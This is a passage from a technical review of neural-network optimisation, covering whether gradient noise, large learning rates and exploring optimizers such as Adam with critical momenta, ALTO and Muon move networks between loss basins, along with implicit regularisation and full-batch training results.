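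Very large steps can also do harm by moving the weights into regions that are too flat. *Flatland* studied full-batch gradient descent with learning rates that adapt to stay at the edge of stability. It found that these rates can drive a network into extremely flat regions before it has learned useful features, and that the network can get stuck there. Limiting the learning rate slightly kept the weights in somewhat sharper valleys and improved test accuracy.

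Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated their main test under more typical conditions, training a ResNet-18 with momentum, weight decay, augmented images and no constraint on the size of its weights. The best starting learning rates were again just above the threshold. Lowering the rate once from there gave about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as good as a standard schedule. The threshold was harder to locate because augmentation kept the network from fitting its training data completely at low rates. A simple convolutional network showed the same pattern more weakly.

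The experiments also included a small vision transformer, trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs in each phase, with extra normalisation layers to keep the high-rate phase stable. The good band of learning rates appeared again, though its advantage was slightly less clear, and beyond it the solutions separated as before. Like the other networks in these experiments, the transformer was trained on the same data hundreds of times, so the result does not carry over directly to a language model trained on most of its text only once.

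## Optimizers designed to explore

Noise and long steps are side effects of ordinary training, but some researchers have built optimizers meant to move the weights out of minima where they would otherwise settle. A better test score from such an optimizer supports the argument for exploration only if the optimizer changed basins more often and those changes caused the improvement.

### Noise, smoothing and restarts

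The oldest approach adds random noise to every step. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh adapted it to batch gradients in 2011, under the name stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Their aim was to sample many plausible settings of the weights, not to find one good setting. With the full-data gradient, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) + √(2ηT)·εₜ

where εₜ is random with variance 1 in every direction and T is a temperature that the user chooses. With small steps and enough time, the weights visit each point as often as the Gibbs distribution predicts, so in theory this method does explore. The difficulty is the time, because by Kramers' formula the wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. The noise is also equally strong in all directions, and noise of that kind made the results worse when Xing and colleagues added it to full-batch descent.

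Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses Langevin noise to measure how wide a valley is. It replaces the loss with

F(w) = −log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

which is low where much of the nearby volume has a low loss. The constant γ sets how near is near. For a valley of curvature a, F at the floor is ½ log(a + γ) plus a constant. With γ = 100, the floor of a valley with curvature 20 is 0.086 higher than that of a valley with curvature 1, even if the original floors are level. To follow the slope of F, the optimizer runs a short noisy chain around the current weights and then moves them towards the chain's average position. The chain probes the surroundings, but the weights themselves change basin only if the smoothing reaches across the hill. In this respect Entropy-SGD is closer to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) than to a search through many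 basins.

Cyclical learning rates, which Leslie Smith proposed in 2015, raise and lower the rate repeatedly, whereas the Knee schedule holds it high once. Each rise lowers the stability threshold, so it can push the weights out of a valley that was stable at the low rate. In 2017 Gao Huang and colleagues saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle and averaged the copies' predictions. Averaging helps only when the copies make different mistakes, but that does not prove that they lie in different basins. Sadrtdinov and colleagues came closer to proving that a network can change basins, because raising the rate in their experiments carried a converged network across an error barrier.

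### Adam with critical momenta

Malviya, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Exploration in Memory-Augmented Adam using Critical Momenta*, aimed to make Adam overshoot narrow minima. They started from an earlier method that keeps a small buffer of past gradients, chosen for their size, and adds the buffer's average to each new gradient. They found that this method gets stuck in sharp valleys because the stored gradients cancel out.

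Suppose a weight has been moving down a steady slope with gradient 2, so its momentum (a running average of gradients with β₁ = 0.9) is also 2. It then enters a narrow valley and bounces between the walls, where the gradient alternates between −10 and 10.

| Step in the valley | Gradient | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.72 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Average | 0 | 1.14 |

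The four buffered gradients alternate around zero and cancel, so they add nothing to the next step, but the four buffered momenta still push the weight in the direction it was moving when it arrived. This effect is temporary because momentum decays by a tenth at every step, and after a few dozen bounces the momenta also alternate around zero. The weight has to leave the minimum before then.

Malviya and colleagues therefore store momenta:

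mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

Mₜ = mₜ + (1/C) · (sum of the C momenta in the buffer)

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Mₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·Mₜ/√vₜ

apart from small corrections that Adam also uses. Each stored momentum has a priority, which starts as the size of the gradient at that step and shrinks by a factor λ at every later step. A new momentum replaces the entry with the lowest priority if its own gradient is larger. Their usual setting for real networks is C = 5 and λ = 0.7.

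The most direct test of escape uses a ten-dimensional version of the two-valley example, with a flat valley at 0 and a sharp one at 1 along each coordinate. Malviya and colleagues started 50 runs at random points between −5 and 5 and counted how many reached the origin. As the sharp valley became sharper, Adam with critical momenta and a buffer of 20 reached the origin more often than Adam, Adam with stored gradients or Adam with SAM. They describe the function as having two global minima, but it has 1,024, all with zero loss, because each coordinate can settle at 0 or 1 independently. With a sharp valley ten times as curved as the flat one, small-step descent would reach the origin from only about one random start in 250. The count therefore measures real changes of basin, though the flattest minimum is the right answer here by definition.

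On two standard test functions of two variables, they averaged the final loss and sharpness over 20 runs.

| Optimizer | Goldstein–Price: loss | Goldstein–Price: sharpness | Levy: loss | Levy: sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.86 | 1.49 | 13.87 | 65.65 |
| Adam with SAM | 3.14 | 1.43 | 13.87 | 65.62 |
| Adam with stored gradients | 0.85 | 1.51 | 13.61 | 64.45 |
| Adam with critical momenta | 0.81 | 1.36 | 12.50 | 62.53 |

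Critical momenta gave the lowest loss and the lowest sharpness on both functions, but the gains were modest. The Levy function's global minimum is zero, so an average loss of 12.50 means most runs still ended far from it.

The next table shows the results for real networks, averaged over five runs. The language task is next-word prediction on the Penn Treebank with a small recurrent network, scored by perplexity (lower is better). The image scores are percentages of correct answers.

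| Optimizer | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 179.4 | 93.9 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| Adam with stored gradients | 174.4 | 93.8 | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| Adam with SAM | 168.7 | 93.7 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Adam with critical momenta | 163.2 | 94.0 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| Adam with SAM and critical momenta | 176.2 | 94.4 | 69.7 | 71.3 |

The margin over the best rival without critical momenta is 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, both within the scatter between runs. On the Penn Treebank it is 5.5, equal to the standard deviation of the winning runs. These margins compare best validation scores on the same data used to choose the settings. The full grid has 36 settings for Adam and 144 for Adam with critical momenta, so the new method had four times as many chances to score well by luck.

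ImageNet is the exception, with a margin of 2.0 points, but the optimizers received little tuning there. In the first version of the paper, Malviya and colleagues said limited computing power had forced them to use default settings on ImageNet, and the later version lists the same learning rate and averaging constants for all five optimizers. All five runs also fell well short of the roughly 77% that the network, EfficientNet-B0, reaches with its designers' much longer training recipe.

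Another, simpler explanation for the gains is that the new optimizer takes longer steps at the same nominal learning rate, η. Suppose a weight's gradient is pure noise with standard deviation s, as it roughly is late in training. Adam divides a momentum of typical size 0.23s by √v = s, so its typical step is 0.23η. The new rule has the same quantity, M, in the numerator and denominator, so its typical step is η, about 4.4 times as long. The learning rates in the grid were ten times apart, so tuning could not have given Adam an equivalent step. Malviya and colleagues tried Adam on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates. Higher rates gave flatter solutions without better accuracy, but the three accuracies were within 0.3 points of one another, too close to support a conclusion.

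Their experiment with plain SGD fits this explanation. SGD does not divide by a running average, so the buffer cannot lengthen its steps in the same way. Adding critical momenta sped up the first half of training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 but barely changed accuracy, which was 93.1% with them and 93.0% without them on CIFAR-10, and 69.6% in both cases on CIFAR-100.

To study exploration in real networks, Malviya and colleagues measured the sharpness of solutions and their distance from the starting weights, which they take as a sign of exploration. On CIFAR-100, Adam with critical momenta travelled farther than Adam and reached flatter solutions. But distance cannot show whether an optimizer changed basins, and it did not track accuracy. Adding SAM to critical momenta left the distance almost unchanged and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Larger buffers gave flatter solutions on CIFAR-10 and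 CIFAR-100, but the default buffer of five gave the best accuracy.

### The E adaptor and ALTO

The optimizer of Zhao and colleagues, which keeps moving along a valley after reaching a minimum, is really an add-on for other optimizers. They call it E, for exploration and exploitation. It changes the gradient before the optimizer uses it:

gₖ → gₖ + αaₖ, where aₖ = β₁aₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)

The term aₖ is a running average of how the gradient changes from step to step. Exploration uses a negative α. ALTO adds E to Lamb, a variant of Adam for very large batches that scales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights.

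The case for a negative α rests on curvature. Close to a minimum, the change in the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the last step:

gₖ − gₖ₋₁ ≈ H(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

With β₁ = 0 and plain gradient descent, the update becomes

wₖ₊₁ − wₖ = −ηgₖ + η|α|·H(wₖ − wₖ₋₁)

The last term repeats the previous step, scaled by the curvature along it. Suppose a weight has just moved 0.1 to the right, from the floor of a valley to a point on its wall, and α = −2. If the curvature is 20, the gradient has risen from 0 to 2, so the modified gradient is 2 − 2 × 2 = −2 and the weight continues up the wall. If the curvature is 1, the modified gradient is −0.1 and the weight continues 20 times more slowly. On a parabola, this update becomes unstable at a curvature of 1/(2η), a quarter of the usual threshold of 2/η, so it would leave some minima where ordinary gradient descent would stay.

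The running average weakens this effect a great deal. Adding up its terms gives

aₖ = (1 − β₁)(gₖ − ḡₖ₋₁)

where ḡₖ₋₁ is a running average of all earlier gradients, with decay β₁. Zhao and colleagues use α = −5 and β₁ = 0.99 for large batches, and the modified gradient is then

0.95gₖ + 0.05ḡₖ₋₁

This is the current gradient plus 5% of the average over roughly the last hundred steps, which amounts to a small amount of very long-lived momentum. On a parabola, plain gradient descent with this setting is stable up to a curvature of about 2.1/η, slightly above the usual threshold. This calculation leaves out ALTO's ordinary momentum and rescaling, but the push out of sharp valleys that motivated the design is almost gone at the default setting. Zhao and colleagues also give another explanation of why the term helps, which fits the formula better. They say it keeps informative gradients from early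 in training and uses them later, when the gradients are mostly noise.

Their largest experiments on images trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The scores are test accuracies in per cent.

| Batch size | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb | 77.06 | 77.11 | 76.92 | 76.89 | 76.66 | 76.42 |
| ALTO | 77.22 | 77.25 | 77.35 | 77.10 | 76.87 | 76.70 |

ALTO scores higher than Lamb at every batch size, by 0.14 to 0.43 points. The Lamb scores come from the paper that introduced Lamb, so the two rows are from different sets of runs. On a smaller network, ResNet-34, with batches of about 4,000, ALTO reached 70.83%, against 70.34% for Lamb and 70.64% for SGD with batches of 256. SGD with the large batch reached only 49.35%. Zhao and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.01, for SGD at both batch sizes, although the scaling rule they describe would make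 it 16 times higher for the large batch, so this result is weak evidence about SGD.

They also trained a GPT-2 language model with 345 million weights for 5,000 steps, using batches of 4,096 sequences. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so its logarithm can be compared with the training loss.

| Optimizer | Training loss | Test perplexity | Test loss | Gap between test and training loss |
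|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTO | 4.33 | 78.37 | 4.36 | 0.03 |
| Lamb | 4.39 | 83.13 | 4.42 | 0.03 |
| AdamW | 4.43 | 86.51 | 4.46 | 0.03 |
| Adam | 4.43 | 87.74 | 4.47 | 0.04 |

Zhao and colleagues call ALTO's lower perplexity an obvious generalisation advantage. However, the generalisation gap is the same for ALTO, Lamb and AdamW, so ALTO's whole lead comes from fitting the training data faster. The same pattern appears in the paper's tests of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. With the full training set in every batch, ALTO scored 49.69% and Lamb 39.91%, but ALTO's training loss was also much lower, at 1.48 against 2.03. With batches of 5,000, both had almost zero training loss and their scores differed by half a point.

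On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16,384, ALTO scored 88.83% with the term meant to make it explore and 88.11% without it. Lamb scored 83.56% on the same task, although Zhao and colleagues say that ALTO without the term (α = 0) is Lamb. The term therefore accounts for only about a seventh of ALTO's lead over Lamb, and the rest must come from other differences in the settings.

The evidence that fits the idea least well is what Zhao and colleagues report about small batches. A positive α usually does slightly better there, though not consistently, and it converges faster, even though its minima are always sharper. They use α = 0.5 by default for batches below 1,000, so their small-batch results, such as 90.12% for Adam with the adaptor against 89.88% without it on CIFAR-10, come from the setting they describe as exploiting and are not evidence for exploration.

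Their explanation is that a negative α does lead to flatter minima, but the gain in generalisation is too small to make up for the higher training loss. This does not refute premise 3, that movement between basins favours solutions that generalise, because the premise concerns solutions with equal training loss and these runs had different losses. It does undercut the conclusion, because in ordinary small-batch training the version of the optimizer that travelled farther and found flatter minima did slightly worse on test data overall. A defender could reply that small batches already provide enough movement, so adding more did not help. Exploration would then be a remedy for large batches, a much narrower claim than the original argument's.

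### Muon and the word "explore"

Muon was not designed to explore, but some of its users describe it in those terms. It treats the momentum of each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In symbols, the momentum is B = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, and Muon replaces it with

O = UVᵀ, then W ← W − ηO

so every pattern gets the same strength. Compared with plain gradient descent, as *Muonᵖ* (2026) puts it, the weights move much more along the weak patterns and less along the strong ones. That paper argues that Muon goes too far and proposes a compromise that keeps some of the original strengths.

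The practitioner's blog post *Understanding Muon Optimizer from the Perspective of Explore-Exploit Trade-Off* argues that Muon explores by trying many directions early on and letting later gradients correct any overshoot, whereas Adam and SGD exploit a few dominant gradient directions and may get stuck in local optima.

Muon explores in the sense that its step covers more directions than a plain gradient descent step. Suppose a small momentum matrix has two directions with strengths (singular values) 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent puts 99.99% of its squared step length into the first direction, while Muon puts half into each. If the momentum equals the current gradient, both steps go downhill. Muon's step then lowers the loss at a rate of 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 per unit of learning rate η, and nothing lifts the weights over a barrier. Muon may well finish in a different basin from gradient descent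 because it takes a different route down, but it doesn't visit several basins and keep the best.

Practical versions of Muon approximate UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) points out that this leaves directions with sufficiently small singular values below full strength.

The best-supported benefit of equal strengths is that the model learns rare facts sooner. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this with a matrix that has to store two facts, the capitals of France and Italy. Suppose the first fact appears 100 times as often as the second, and the loss is the squared error weighted by frequency. If the learning rate is set so that gradient descent learns the common fact in one step, the error on the rare fact falls by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps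 to reach 1% of its initial value. With a step size of 0.01, Muon learns both facts in 100 steps. Adam would also do well here, because each fact has its own weight. Wang and colleagues prove that when facts share weights, Adam can learn some of them much worse than others, while Muon remains balanced. The loss in this example has only one basin, so Muon's advantage here cannot come from exploration.

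They then trained a 160-million-weight language model on web text for 10,000 steps. Muon reached a validation loss of 3.565 and Adam 3.924. Using Muon only for the parts of the network that previous work identifies as storing facts gave a loss of 3.586, achieving 94% of Muon's improvement over Adam. On a separate task with many rare classes, both optimizers did well on common classes, and Muon did better on rare ones.

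Four of the same researchers, with a new co-author, looked at curvature in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For an update Z that is subtracted from the weights, the fall in loss is approximately

⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩

The first part is the decrease in loss from going downhill, and the second is the increase caused by curvature along the step. They tuned the learning rates of both optimizers and compared them at equal validation loss in a 124-million-weight model. The downhill decreases and step lengths were similar, but the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. They also proved that Muon can beat gradient descent on certain quadratic losses, which again have a single basin. On this evidence, Muon makes more progress per step because it avoids concentrating its step in the steepest directions, whereas an optimizer that escapes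 valleys by overshooting moves mostly in those directions.

A third result suggests that equal strengths are not essential either. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd optimizer called Kaon, which replaces the singular values with numbers that look random. It repeatedly applies x → 4.1x(1 − x²)² to them, a rule that is extremely sensitive to its starting value. In learning-rate sweeps on small GPT-style models, with three runs at each setting, Kaon closely matched Muon. Removing only the largest singular values from SGD's update helped but did not close the gap to Muon.

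Kaon is also close to the blog post's proposed experiment of adding noise to the singular values to explore more. The random singular values did not hurt performance, but they did not improve on Muon either. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that the exact singular values hardly matter as long as the update suppresses the dominant patterns, and that Muon succeeds because it makes a good step size easy to find. They also cite benchmarks in which Muon's lead shrinks when rival optimizers are properly tuned.

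### What a convincing test would control

The ways in which these studies fall short suggest five requirements for a test of an exploring optimizer.

- **Equally tuned baselines.** Every optimizer needs the same number of trials, on data that plays no part in the final score. Otherwise the method with more settings has an advantage.
- **A matched effective learning rate.** The same nominal rate can give steps of very different lengths, as the 4.4-fold difference between Adam and its critical-momenta version shows. Experimenters need to measure the steps and compare runs in which they are equally long.
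- **Matched noise.** An equal batch size is a start, but an optimizer that rescales the gradient rescales its noise as well, so the random part of each step has to match too.
- **A direct measure of basin changes.** The branching test provides one, if the experimenter allows for copies with reordered neurons. Distance and sharpness do not.
- **Test error at equal training loss.** Without this, faster fitting looks like better generalisation, as in the GPT-2 results for ALTO.

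| Study | Tuned baselines | Effective learning rate | Noise | Basin changes | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malviya and colleagues | Partly: more settings for the new method, and one shared setting on ImageNet | Not matched | Same batch size only | In toy landscapes only | Best validation score, not at equal training loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partly: a few settings each, and some Lamb scores from another paper | Not matched | Same batch size only | Not measured | Yes, but not at equal training loss |
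| Wang and colleagues, on rare facts | Not for the runs that mix Muon and Adam | Not matched | Not tested | Not measured | Validation loss |
| Wang and colleagues, on curvature | Yes | Step lengths measured and similar | Not tested | Not measured | Validation loss, used to match the runs |
| Shumaylov and colleagues | Yes, by learning-rate sweeps | Partly, through the sweeps | Not tested | Not measured | Validation loss |

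The three Muon studies were designed to explain fast training, which did not require counting basins. The other two make claims about exploration, but neither counted basin changes in a real network.

The E adaptor would be a good place to start, because one parameter, α, is supposed to switch exploration on and off. An experimenter could train the same network with α at −5, 0 and 0.5, tune the learning rate separately for each, and use the branching test to check whether runs with negative α change basin more often. If they do not, any difference in test error must have another cause.

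## Noise without exploration: regularisation and single-pass training

Noise and long steps can improve a network even if they never move it to another basin. On one account, they act like an extra penalty in the loss, which biases training towards some solutions without any search. On another account, which applies to single-pass training, noise changes only the speed and steadiness of training, so the only reason to accept it is that small batches need little computation.

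### The penalty hidden in a gradient step

An ideal form of descent would follow the slope of the loss continuously, correcting its direction at every instant. Mathematicians call this motion gradient flow. Gradient descent reads the slope once and then moves in a straight line, so each step ends slightly off the flow's path. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated what this error amounts to. Starting from w, the two methods arrive at

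gradient flow for a time η: w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + smaller terms

one gradient step: w − η∇L

They then looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow ends where the gradient step does. Adding a term ηL₁ to the loss shifts the end of the flow by −η²∇L₁, which cancels the extra term if ∇L₁ = ½H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², L₁ must be ¼‖∇L‖², and the modified loss is

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

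Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately like gradient flow on a loss with an added penalty on steepness, proportional to the learning rate. Barrett and Dherin call this implicit gradient regularisation. The penalty appears only in comparison with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing full-batch descent with the straight-line step −η∇L would show no penalty.

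The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of L is still a minimum of L̃. Barrett and Dherin state explicitly that it does not help gradient descent escape from local minima. It acts on the way down. In the two-weight network from the discussion of flatness, the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and every point with uv = 1 is a solution. With e = uv − 1 for the error and D = u² − v² for the imbalance between the weights, one gradient step gives exactly

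Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²eₜ²)Dₜ

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance D constant, while finite steps shrink it. Solutions with a smaller imbalance are flatter, because the sharpness of a solution is √(D² + 4). Starting from u = 3 and v = 1, tiny steps lead to a solution with sharpness 8.2, and steps with η = 0.2 lead to one with sharpness 6.4. The stability threshold at η = 0.2 is 10, so the sharper solution would also have been stable at that step size. Both solutions lie on one connected curve, so the longer steps improved flatness without any exploration.

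Barrett and Dherin found the same effect in a two-weight model of this kind, where higher learning rates led to solutions with smaller weights. In five-layer networks on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates were associated with smaller gradients and better test accuracy. They also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised the ResNet-18's test accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. This experiment is more informative because a higher learning rate changes many things besides the penalty. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the calculation to Adam.

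The formula fails when steps are long enough to overshoot. On a parabola with curvature a and ηa = 1.6, a gradient step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.6, so the weight lands on the other side. Gradient flow on L̃ multiplies it by 0.06 and never crosses the minimum. The penalty explanation therefore does not cover the long steps that carry weights between valleys.

### The mini-batch version

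Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did the same calculation for SGD over one epoch of m = N/B batches. SGD computes each batch's gradient after it has stepped along the earlier batches, so the total displacement contains a curvature correction for every pair of batches. No batch comes after itself, however. Averaged over all possible orders, the corrections match those of gradient flow except for the terms that would pair each batch with itself. The missing terms amount to a penalty:

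L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇L̂ₖ(w)‖²

where L̂ₖ is the loss on batch k. This splits into the full-batch penalty and a new part:

L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇L̂ₖ − ∇L‖²

The new part penalises points where the gradient varies between batches. For a large training set it is approximately η/(4B) times the total variance of the single-example gradients, so its strength depends on η/B, the same ratio that sets the noise scale. So when flatness or accuracy varies with η/B, as flatness did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the cause could be noise moving the weights between basins or the penalty acting within one basin.

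The calculation describes the average of many runs and ignores their scatter. It also assumes that mη is small, which Smith and his co-authors call an extreme approximation.

They tested the formula on a small wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs in batches of 32 without momentum or batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 1/512, adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy. The best penalty strength was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the penalty. Without the penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy, but with the penalty the two rates were equal. The penalised runs took steps an eighth as long as the best ordinary runs and had an eighth of their noise scale, so most of the benefit of a high learning rate in this network did not depend on strong noise or long steps.

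In a second experiment, Smith, Dherin and colleagues held the noise scale fixed and varied the step length, repeating batches as Mohtashami and colleagues did. Taking n steps on each batch, each 1/n as long, weakens the penalty n-fold. After 400 epochs, a larger network reached 93.5% with n = 1 and 88.8% with n = 16, although the second run made 16 times as many updates. This counts against the idea that η/B alone determines the benefit. It does not show that the penalty is responsible, because shorter steps also raise the stability threshold, and repeated batches weaken the noise in steep directions.

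### Label noise

The penalty in the two-weight network stops acting once the error reaches zero. Label noise, which adds a fresh random number ε to the label at every step, keeps the penalty active. The error in the formula for D becomes uv − 1 − ε, which never settles at zero. With η = 0.1 and ε equal to +0.5 or −0.5, the imbalance shrinks by at least 0.25% a step on average. After 2,000 steps, less than 1% of it typically remains, and the weights have drifted along the valley floor to near the flattest solution, u = v = 1.

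*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, by Andriushchenko, Varre and their co-authors, shows that for squared loss, SGD with single examples is exactly full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the labels. Like other gradient noise under squared loss, this noise fades as the network fits its data, but large steps can prevent this by keeping the loss up. In a one-weight example, the researchers prove that for a range of learning rates the weight bounces between the sides of a valley forever and the loss stays between two positive values.

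The bouncing then acts as a steady source of noise that removes unnecessary weights. In a diagonal linear network, each input has an effective weight uv. For an input that is irrelevant to the labels, the noise changes u by s·v and v by s·u, where s is random with mean zero. Each step therefore multiplies u + v by 1 + s and u − v by 1 − s. If s is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, whose product is 0.99. After 1,000 steps, both quantities have typically shrunk to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of their starting size. For inputs that matter, the gradient keeps restoring the weights. When the learning rate falls, the network settles on a solution that uses few inputs.

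For deeper networks, the researchers conjecture that the same noise reduces the number of features active on each input, and their experiments on networks of increasing complexity support this. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum or augmentation. Its test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule, and training longer at the high rate helped even though the training loss had stopped falling. Iyer and colleagues attributed the same pattern to a long search for a rare wide minimum. It would also appear if the network slowly dropped unneeded features, which would explain why nearly all their runs improved gradually.

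### The order in which a network learns

Large learning rates may also matter because they delay some kinds of learning. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, built a dataset with two kinds of pattern. A linear rule can fit the first kind, but the pattern is noisy and takes many examples to learn properly. The second needs a non-linear rule but has only a few variants, so a network can memorise it from a few examples. Of the training examples, 20% contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorisable one and 60% both.

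A network trained at a small learning rate memorises the second, memorisable pattern first. It then classifies the 60% of examples with both patterns correctly, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and it has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% that contain only that pattern. At a large rate, noise prevents the network from fitting the fine distinctions that the memorisable pattern requires. It therefore learns the noisy pattern from all 80% of the examples that contain it, and learns the memorisable one after the rate falls. Li and colleagues prove both outcomes for a two-layer network with random noise added to its gradients. Both networks end with a low training loss, but the one trained at the small rate does worse on new examples of the noisy pattern.

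They looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10 by giving the images a small patch that a network could memorise. The network trained with a small learning rate memorised the patch immediately, relied on it too much and lost accuracy on unmodified images. The network trained with a large learning rate ignored the patch until the rate dropped. Adding noise inside the network and reducing it partway through training gives the same theoretical guarantee at a small learning rate.

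In this account, noise only has to stop the weights from settling on the memorised pattern too early. The weights do not need to enter a basin and leave it again.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that their best image classifiers' preference for medium-fine detail grew stronger after they lowered the learning rate, which fits Li's theory less well. They note that earlier work had assumed large rates favour features that are easy to fit but hard to generalise from. Their results suggest that a network may learn more complex features when these are more useful for the task. At still higher rates the preference weakened, so the learning rate changes which features a network uses, but a simple ordering from easy to hard does not describe how.

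### Matching SGD without randomness

If noise helps only by acting as a penalty, it should be possible to remove the noise and add the penalty by hand. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images at every step. They changed the usual recipe one stage at a time.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
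|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same recipe | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a slow warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the peak learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient, here at 0.25, which shortens the steps that would otherwise be longest. The penalty is the mini-batch formula with the training set divided into fixed blocks. Computing its exact gradient is expensive, so Geiping and colleagues approximated it by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient a tiny step uphill:

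∇½‖g(w)‖² ≈ [g(w + εg) − g(w)]/ε

Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD gave 95.81%, within the scatter of the result without it, as expected if SGD already supplies the penalty implicitly.

The run that reached 95.68% still randomly flipped and cropped the images. To remove this last source of randomness, the researchers made ten augmented copies of each image before training and never changed them. Full-batch training on the enlarged dataset reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Clipping and the penalty mattered here too, since longer full-batch training without them reached only 88.44%. With the original images and no augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for specially tuned SGD. Full-batch training also took more computation than SGD, because its 3,000 steps required ten times as many passes over the data.

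Smith, Elsen and De (2020) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, so that large batches had as many steps to reduce the loss as small ones, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size.

| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
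|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Test accuracy rises with batch size and then drops sharply. Batches of 16,384, the largest, reached a lower training loss than batches of 2,048 but scored five points lower on test images. They also did worse than batches of 256, whose training loss was twelve times as high. Smaller batches therefore have an advantage when moderate batches are compared with very large ones, but within the range that most people use, larger batches did better at equal step counts.

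The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Smith, Elsen and De reduced the noise and retuned the learning rate without adding a replacement for the noise, and accuracy fell. Geiping and colleagues lost even more accuracy when they did this, but recovered it by adding other techniques, including an explicit penalty. In terms of the modified loss, a very large batch removes most of the penalty on differences between batch gradients, and the explicit penalty restores it.

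Smith, Elsen and De also increased the length of training 128-fold with batches of 64. The learning rate that minimised the training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that maximised test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. They infer that there is an ideal noise level early in training, whatever the length of the run. The result would also follow if the penalty had an ideal strength.

Geiping's experiment shows that a network can match SGD on CIFAR-10 without noise, but exploration may still have helped, because weights can move to another basin without randomness. The full-batch runs trained near the edge of stability, and clipping reduced the sudden spikes in the loss without removing them. Overshooting steps could have carried the weights into another basin during those spikes.

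Long steps may also have contributed to the final accuracy. Doubling the peak learning rate to 0.8 added 0.7 points of accuracy with the penalty on blocks of 32, and nothing without the penalty. But it also doubled the strength of the penalty, which was tied to the learning rate. Showing that exploration is unnecessary would require applying the branching test to a full-batch run and finding no change of basin.

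### One pass over the data

All of these experiments trained models on the same images many times. Vyas and colleagues asked whether noise still helps when training makes only a single pass through the data. They trained three models with both single and repeated passes, varied the batch size, and compared results after equal numbers of steps, averaging over at least four runs.

| Model | Single-pass data | Multi-pass data | Optimizer |
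|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10 | A random 50,000 of them | SGD with momentum |
| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional classifier | ImageNet for 10 epochs, with augmentation | A tenth of ImageNet | AdamW |
| GPT-2-small, a 124-million-weight language model | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of it | Adam |

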